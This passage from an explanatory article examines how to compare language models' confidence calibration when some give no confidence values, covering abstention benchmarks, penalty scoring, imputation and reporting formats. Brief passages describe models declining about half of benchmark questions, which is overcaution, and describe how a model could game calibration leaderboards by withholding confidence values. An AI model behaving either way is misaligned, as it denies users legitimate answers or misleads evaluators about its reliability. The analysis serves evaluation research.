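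Any other pattern, such as answering at 0.9 but declining at 0.5, contradicts the rule and indicates noise or a misunderstanding. The evaluator can then check how often the model's answers in each group are right. In the third row, between 75 and 90% should be. These checks produce a coarse calibration curve from choices alone. Kalai and colleagues call the underlying property *behavioral calibration* and propose auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

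The brackets are reliable only if the model tries to maximise its points. A model that is 85% sure may still decline at *t* = 0.75 because it was trained to be cautious. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, models sometimes declined to answer despite stating high confidence.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. If model B answers everything at *t* = 0.9 and gets 80% right, it may be overconfident by at least 10 points, or it may ignore the penalty and answer every question regardless. To tell these apart, the evaluator can mix in questions that nobody could answer with 90% confidence, such as the result of tomorrow's coin toss. A model that replies "heads" is ignoring the rule, while one that declines the coin toss and answers the rest can follow it, though it may recognise only the most obvious cases of ignorance.

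In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA at four thresholds, stating the scoring rule in each prompt. They used an equivalent form of the rule, in which a right answer earns 1, declining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, then converted the results to the penalty scale. The last column below, calculated from the first, shows what each model would have scored at *t* = 0.5 if it had given the same answers as at *t* = 0 and never declined.

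| Model | Score at *t* = 0 | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.5 without declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, so the rule did affect their choices. Their scores were positive at *t* = 0.5 but negative at penalties of 3 and 9. A model that answers only when its chance of being right is above *t* has an expected score of at least zero, so the negative scores are evidence of overconfidence, even though the models never stated how confident they were.

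With enough thresholds, the choices even yield a Brier score. Take the form of the rule in which declining earns *t*, and let *t* run evenly from 0 to 1. A model with confidence *p* answers at every threshold below *p* and declines at every threshold above it. Its average score for the question is *p* + (1 − *p*²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − *p*²)/2 if it is wrong. Over a whole test this comes to

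$$\text{average score} = \frac{1 + \text{accuracy} - BS}{2}$$

Model A averages (1 + 0.74 − 0.154)/2 = 0.793. Model B always answers, so its average is its accuracy, 0.800. When every threshold counts equally, B scores slightly higher because its greater knowledge outweighs A's better judgement. The formula gives B a Brier score of 0.20, as it would if B were always certain, but that score describes B's confidence only if B was following the rule.

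### Benchmarks that give credit for declining

Some benchmarks ask questions that have no proper answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that are unanswerable, lack essential details, rest on false premises or have similar faults. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional reasoning training made models worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it. Both studies are more than a year old, and they test whether a model can detect a flaw in the question, not whether it can recognize the limits of its own memory.

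For questions that do have answers, the best-documented test is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Their index builds on a suggestion by SimpleQA's developers to subtract a penalty for wrong answers:

$$OI = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions. An incorrect answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, so the break-even confidence is 50%. The prompt doesn't include this figure. In the example reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the model is told only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that declines whenever it is less than 80% sure follows that instruction but still loses points.

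At the launch in November 2025, the best of the 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that scored zero by declining every question would have come fourth.

By spring 2026, scores were much higher, and two leading models differed in the same way as models A and B. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 at 20 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 in April, although GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. We can use these figures to estimate how often each model was right, was wrong or declined to answer, and what it would score if wrong answers were penalized differently.

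| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 46% |
| Wrong | 37% | 20% |
| Declined or partly right | 6% | 35% |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 39 | 36 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 20 | 26 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −54 | −13 |

GPT-5.5 comes out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two thirds of the credit for a right one. Artificial Analysis chose a penalty of 1, and that choice determined the ranking.

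In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The company now labels the test version 1.1, so the scores may not be strictly comparable with those from April. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three quarters of those it did not get right. Its high index therefore comes more from answering correctly than from declining questions it would have got wrong.

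The lowest hallucination rate on the same page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly everything, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, found that three models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of its questions or more, and warns that this severely limits their usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. When two models give the same number of correct answers, the one with fewer wrong answers scores higher under any penalty above zero.

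### Handing the question to a teammate

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so psychologists sometimes give them perception or memory tasks of varying difficulty and let them opt out of trials. An animal that opts out mainly where it would have failed may be sensitive to its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, cites these experiments as the inspiration for two games he played with language models.

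In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's number of correct answers. Delegating raises the team's expected score when the model is less likely to be right than the teammate, so the teammate's accuracy serves as the threshold *t*. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate.

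Ackerman compared these decisions with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, because a model might delegate based on those signs alone, without using any internal information about what it knows. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest correlation after these controls was 0.3. Many models showed a significant effect on some question sets, but few did on all four. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also tested whether greater uncertainty in those probabilities predicted delegation. That correlation reached almost 0.5.

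Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and the OpenAI models were almost always biased towards answering. This is direct evidence that factors other than certainty can lead a model to answer when, at the given threshold, it should decline. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the more recent ones tended to do better, so current models may delegate more sensibly.

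In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To give a different one, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answer after this message with how often they changed it after a neutral message that the reply had been lost. Even the best models achieved only about half of the possible increase in changed answers. The game mainly tests whether a model can predict its own answer, so it reveals less about confidence than the Delegate Game does.

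Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and a pass scored 0, as in AA-Omniscience. The overall pattern was similar, but decisions to pass followed how hard a question looked more closely than decisions to delegate had. Declining whatever looks hard can still earn a good score if those are the questions the model gets wrong, but often they weren't. Several models delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

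## How should a comparison treat a model with no confidence signal?

A penalty score can rank models A and B without confidence values, but it leaves B's calibration entry in the results table empty. The evaluator can leave B out, fill in a value, report B's range of possible results, or use one method that works for every model. The evaluator can also report separately whether each model gives a usable signal and, if so, how well calibrated it is.

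Often a model gives confidence values for only some of its answers. A third invented model, C, answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It states 70% confidence on 30 answers, of which 21 are right, and gives no confidence value for the other 70, of which 49 are right.

### Filling in a value

Filling a gap by a rule that the evaluator chose is called imputation. If the evaluator enters the same confidence *k* for all of B's answers, B's 80% accuracy fixes both scores:

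$$ECE = |0.8 - k| \qquad BS = 0.16 + (k - 0.8)^2$$

| Value entered for every answer | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 |

B's rank by ECE therefore depends on the confidence value the evaluator enters for it. Compared with a rival whose ECE is 0.10, B ranks ahead if the evaluator enters anything between 70% and 90%, and behind otherwise. Entering B's own accuracy, 80%, is not a neutral choice, because the same rule would give every silent model a perfect ECE on every test.

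The evaluator's choice of constant matters less with the Brier score, because no constant brings B below 0.16 and A scores 0.154. But if B had answered 81 questions correctly instead of 80, its lowest possible score would be 0.1539, and an evaluator who entered 81% would rank B first. The Brier skill score avoids this problem, since A scores 0.20 and no constant can score above 0. Even so, the comparison only shows that A's confidence is more informative than a constant supplied by the evaluator. B might have given varied and useful values if it had given any.

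Filling C's 70 gaps with 100% gives an ECE of 0.21, and filling them with 70%, the only value C states, gives 0.

Filling in a missing confidence value does little harm when nobody reads it as the model's belief. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had language models score up to 32 attempts at a computer task, then picked the attempt with the highest score. They ranked attempts with unreadable scores below all the others, which made those attempts less likely to be picked but attributed no opinion to the model.

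### Leaving out the model or the answers

The evaluator should leave B out of the calibration ranking rather than invent a score for it, but keep its row in the table, since removing the row would hide the highest accuracy of the three models.

With C, the evaluator might drop only the 70 answers without a confidence value. C then has an ECE of 0 and ties with A for first place, based on 30 answers that all have the same confidence. The zero is also partly luck, because a model that always states 70% and has a true success rate of 70% would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average in a test of 30 questions.

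Some researchers set a limit on missing data. In the study of seven small models, Cacioli excluded any combination of model and prompt from the planned tests if the parser failed on more than 30% of the replies. That rule would exclude C, which has 70% of its values missing. Missing data below the limit can still distort a result if the answers with a value differ from those without one.

Answers with a confidence signal usually differ from those without one, because whatever causes the signal to be missing tends to affect some questions more than others. A model may run out of space on a hard problem before it states its confidence, or refuse questions on one topic. In Cacioli's study, the parser failed on 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. At these rates, a model with 70 right and 30 wrong answers would lose about 13 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the rest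 would be 67.8%. If the model always stated 97% confidence, its overconfidence would appear to be 29 points instead of 27.

That distortion is small, and Cacioli's main finding still holds. When he counted the unreadable replies as replies without variation, the average share of near-maximum confidence rose only from 91.7% to 92.7%. He had planned to treat the failures as random but reports that they were not strictly random. The paper gives one pair of failure rates for all the models together, so some of the difference between the two rates may come from models that were both more accurate and harder to parse.

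An evaluator can correct for uneven losses because every answer has a correctness label. Weighting each remaining right answer by 1/(1 − 0.188) and each remaining wrong answer by 1/(1 − 0.101) restores the original accuracy. But this assumes that the right answers without a stated value had the same confidence as the right answers with one, and likewise for the wrong answers. The evaluator can't test that assumption with the available data. C's accuracy is 70% with or without a stated value, so the weights would change nothing, yet C might have been 95% sure of every answer it gave without one.

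### Reporting the range

The evaluator can calculate the best and worst results that the missing values allow, instead of choosing one value. For C, the range depends on what the evaluator assumes about the 70 missing values.

| Assumption about C's missing values | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Any value on any answer | 0 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.76 |
| One value for all 70 answers | 0 to 0.49 | 0.21 to 0.55 |
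| One value for all 70, at least 50% | 0 to 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| 100% on all 70 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

An ECE of 0.70 would require C to have had 0% confidence in each of the 49 right answers and 100% in each of the 21 wrong ones. Few people would expect that of a real model, but ruling it out takes an assumption, and the table shows each assumption. If C's missing values were all the same, A would have the better Brier score whatever that value was, but C might have had a better score than A if they could vary.

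Without assumptions about the missing confidence values, the range of possible Brier scores is as wide as the share of values missing. For B, all of them are missing, so the range is 0 to 1, which covers every possible score. When few values are missing, the bounds can be narrow enough to decide a comparison. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.25 on 95 answers and no confidence value for 5 others. Its score on all 100 must lie between 0.2375 and 0.2875, so A is ahead whatever values the evaluator fills in. Bounds are therefore the best treatment when a few values are missing, and they also show when too many are missing to rank a model.

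### How forecasting tournaments treat missing forecasts

Organisers of forecasting tournaments have long had to score people who skip questions, and have written down their rules. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark on which language models and people estimate the probability of future events. The public forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open explain their scoring in the *Scores FAQ* and *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, respectively. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports on a tournament that combined human forecasters with machine models.

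| Tournament | What a gap receives | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| *ForecastBench*, questions from prediction markets | The crowd's forecast on the due date | Copying the market |
| *ForecastBench*, questions from statistical data | 50% | Knowing nothing |
| Metaculus tournaments | A Peer score of 0 | An average forecaster |
| GJ Open | A Relative Brier Score of 0 | A median forecaster |
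| *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, no forecast at all | Equal probability for every option | Knowing nothing |
| *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, days before a late first forecast | The median score of the group | A median forecaster |

None of these rules treats a missing forecast as a claim of certainty. They differ in how accurate they assume the forecast would have been, and some are generous. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its rule for market questions may seem too generous, but defends it because participants should gain no advantage by copying prices from the market websites. In practice, the best models gave a forecast for every question.

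The 2024 rule could have favored models that skipped market questions, because it gave them the market price as their forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis posted on a forum, compared 527 entries on the benchmark with the market price on the same questions. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Under the 2024 rule, a model that skipped every market question would therefore have beaten most of the models that tried. According to Dominus, by August 2026 the benchmark filled gaps with 50% and listed only models that had answered at least 95% of the questions.

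Metaculus and GJ Open let people choose their questions, so forecasters can protect their scores by skipping any question on which they expect to do worse than average. Metaculus offsets this by making prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score. Someone who averages 10 points on 100 questions therefore has four times the claim on the prize money of someone who averages 10 points on 50. GJ Open multiplies each score by the share of days on which the person had an active forecast. It also forbids deleting forecasts, so nobody can withdraw one that is about to score badly.

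People who choose their questions can also improve a raw Brier score by picking easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes about data from GJ Open. That study therefore rescales each score by the mean and spread of all scores on the same question, and admits that it is hard to justify one such adjustment over another. *ForecastBench* first ranked its entrants by plain Brier score. The organisation that runs it explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this broke down once forecasters were answering different sets of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the adjusted score that replaced it:

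$$ABS_i = BS_i - \gamma_i + \bar{\gamma}$$

Here *γ<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated difficulty of question *i*, and *γ̄* is a reference mean. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has ranked entrants by 100 × (1 − √*ABS*), where *ABS* is the average adjusted score, or zero if that average is negative.

The adjustment can change a forecaster's score even when the forecasts stay the same. Dominus found that the index for a group of expert human forecasters fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. The reference mean had risen as harder questions were added to the pool. A score that depends on a changing set of questions should therefore be reported with its date.

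Only some of these solutions carry over to language models that answer questions. In a tournament, everyone forecasts the same event, so the crowd's probability is a reasonable substitute for a missing one. But a language model's confidence is about its own answer. If A answers "Canberra" with 90% confidence and B answers "Sydney", A's 90% can't replace B's missing confidence. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) includes a "defer to the crowd" method that estimates a missing forecast from other forecasts of the same target, but it does this to build a joint forecast, not to grade the absent forecaster. Adjusting for difficulty could correct for a model stating its confidence only on easy questions, but not for a model stating it only when it was well calibrated.

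Evaluators can announce in advance how they will handle missing confidence values, require a minimum coverage, and keep every value a model gives.

### Measuring every model the same way

To include every model, a comparison needs a measure of confidence that every model can supply. Suvarna and colleagues used one such measure with three models on 100 computer tasks. Before each task, they showed the model only the instructions and asked for its probability of success, using the same prompt every time. They asked five times and averaged the replies. They then had each model attempt every task 32 times and compared the average estimate with the results. They calculated 95% intervals for their reported measures by resampling the tasks 1,000 times.

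The last column below gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the model's mean confidence. It is calculated from the success rates and the overconfidence.

| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.39 |

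GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the three models, was the least overconfident. The comparison is fair because nobody had to fill in a value or mix two kinds of measurement. But each model's Brier score is almost the same as the constant's, so the ranking reflects how often the models succeeded and how far their average confidence exceeded that rate. It is little evidence that any of them could predict which tasks it would fail. Taking every model's confidence from the same source prevents gaps in the comparison, but the values may still be uninformative.

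The source of confidence also has to be available for every model in the comparison. If one provider doesn't return token probabilities, the evaluator can't use them for any of the models, even if they are the best signal for the others. If some models don't reply with a percentage either, the remaining option is to measure how often each model's repeated answers agree.

The evaluator must then measure all the models again, including those that already state their confidence. In the earlier example, agreement among ten samples matched B's accuracy and would give B a Brier score of 0.15, slightly better than the 0.154 A received for its stated percentages. Ranking B first on those scores would compare a sampling procedure with a statement that users can read. A's agreement might score better or worse than its stated confidence, so the evaluator can't compare A and B on agreement until A's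 has been measured too.

### What each rule rewards

Developers train models against the measures that evaluators publish, so a rule for missing values can change how many values go missing. The formula used above for model B shows the effect of any fixed rule. For a group of answers with confidence *p*, of which a share *q* are right, the Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

If the model gives no confidence value, the evaluator can enter *k* in place of *p*. The model then gets a better score by not giving a value whenever *k* is closer to the true success rate than the model's own value would have been.

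| Model's habit | Score if it states this | Score if silent, filled with 50% | Score if silent, filled with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95%, right 60% of the time | 0.3625 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| States 70%, right 90% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| States 80%, right 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A calibrated model never improves its score by omitting its confidence, whichever constant the evaluator substitutes. Substituting 50% protects the overconfident model in the first row from a worse score, and substituting 100% does the same for the underconfident model in the second. Current models are more often overconfident than underconfident, so 100% better deters them from omitting their confidence on difficult questions.

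Entering "not applicable" is the most lenient rule, because a model that states no confidence then gets no calibration score. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model that are both right 60% of the time. The first states 95% confidence in every answer, and the second states none. A leaderboard using this rule would show an ECE of 0.35 for the first version and a dash for the second. The developer would look better by releasing the second version, although its users would lose a confidence figure that they could have learned to discount.

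Treating silence as 100% confidence prevents a model from avoiding a calibration penalty by giving no confidence signal, but it is unfair when nobody asked for one. Most published benchmark results contain only answers, so the rule would score every model in them as if it were certain of every answer. The developer could not have avoided the resulting penalty, which would reflect how the benchmark was run rather than anything the model did.

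A confidence signal can be missing for different reasons, and asking the model for a percentage helps the evaluator tell them apart. A model that was never asked has no result yet. If the evaluator clearly asked for a percentage and the model replied without one, the missing value is a finding about the model under that prompt. If the provider has switched off token probabilities, the gap reflects the provider's decision and implies nothing about how well the model judges its own answers. A penalty makes sense only if the model could have given a value and the instructions said beforehand what would happen if it didn't.

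### Reporting an absence

Published reports seldom make these distinctions. The review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, which found no calibration results for nine model families, also covered DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report documented calibration but later releases did not. The review does not establish whether developers have included calibration in the system cards of newer models.

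Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that major leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw comparable to omitting basic training settings. They argue that most benchmarks already provide the necessary data. The proposal would press evaluators to ask models for confidence, which is the easiest way to fill in most missing confidence data. But it doesn't specify what to report when a model is asked for its confidence and gives none. If the column contains only ECE, a constant confidence value can still score very well.

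*ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for health economics, addresses what to do when there is no calibration result to report. It lists ten areas that researchers should cover when they use language models to produce or analyse evidence, including calibration and uncertainty. Researchers should report whether they assessed uncertainty, how they quantified it and whether the model's confidence appeared well calibrated. If the area doesn't apply, for example because the task doesn't use confidence estimates, they should say so and briefly explain why.

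Requiring a reason is better than allowing a blank, because a reader can judge whether the reason is good. But the example given of a valid reason is weak. Any study that never asked for confidence makes no use of confidence estimates, so an evaluator could justify the omission by citing the omission itself.

The guidelines' optional scoring system adds to the problem. It awards 3 points for an area that is "Clearly Reported" or "Not Applicable", 2 for "Ambiguous" and 1 for "Not Reported". Fleurence and colleagues tried it on a study of a model that screens research abstracts and gave the study 24 points out of 30, with calibration rated "Ambiguous". If the researchers had declared calibration not applicable and the graders had accepted that, the total would have been 25. The points measure how complete a report is, and Fleurence and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of rigour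 or using them to rank studies. A leaderboard that used the same scale would reward the lack of a confidence signal, which it is meant to expose.

### Reporting in two parts

A comparison is most informative when it reports whether a model has a confidence signal separately from how well calibrated that signal is. The evaluator first records how many answers have a confidence value, why the others have none, and whether the values vary with correctness. The evaluator then reports calibration scores only for models whose values do vary with correctness. If a model always states the same value, the table should still include the gap between that value and the model's accuracy.

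This format doesn't produce a single ranking by calibration, which is a drawback for someone who has to choose one model. But any ranking that included B would rest on a value B did not produce. A buyer who needs one number can use a penalty score, with the penalty based on how much harm a wrong answer would do them. A buyer who needs confidence values should measure all the candidates using one common source for those values, and should count a model's failure to supply them as a reason to choose another.

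The sample table below assumes that the evaluator asked all three models for a confidence percentage with every answer and checked the raw replies for parsing errors. Model C's AUROC covers only the 30 answers for which it gave a confidence value, and the score is 0.5 because those values are all the same.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| **Part 1: the signal** | | | |
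| Answers with a stated value | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Reason for gaps | None missing | Asked, gave no value | Asked, gave no value |
| Accuracy with a value / without | 74% / no such answers | No such answers / 80% | 70% / 70% |
| Different values used | 2 (50% and 90%) | None | 1 (70%) |
| AUROC | 0.75 | Not measurable | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers with no stated confidence | 0 | 20 | 21 |
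| Usable signal? | Yes | No, missing | No, mostly missing and otherwise constant |
| **Part 2: calibration** | | | |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | Not measurable | 0 points, on 30 answers |
| ECE | 0 | Not measurable | Not ranked; 0 to 0.70 over all 100 answers |
| Brier score | 0.154 | Not measurable | Not ranked; 0.06 to 0.76 over all 100 answers |
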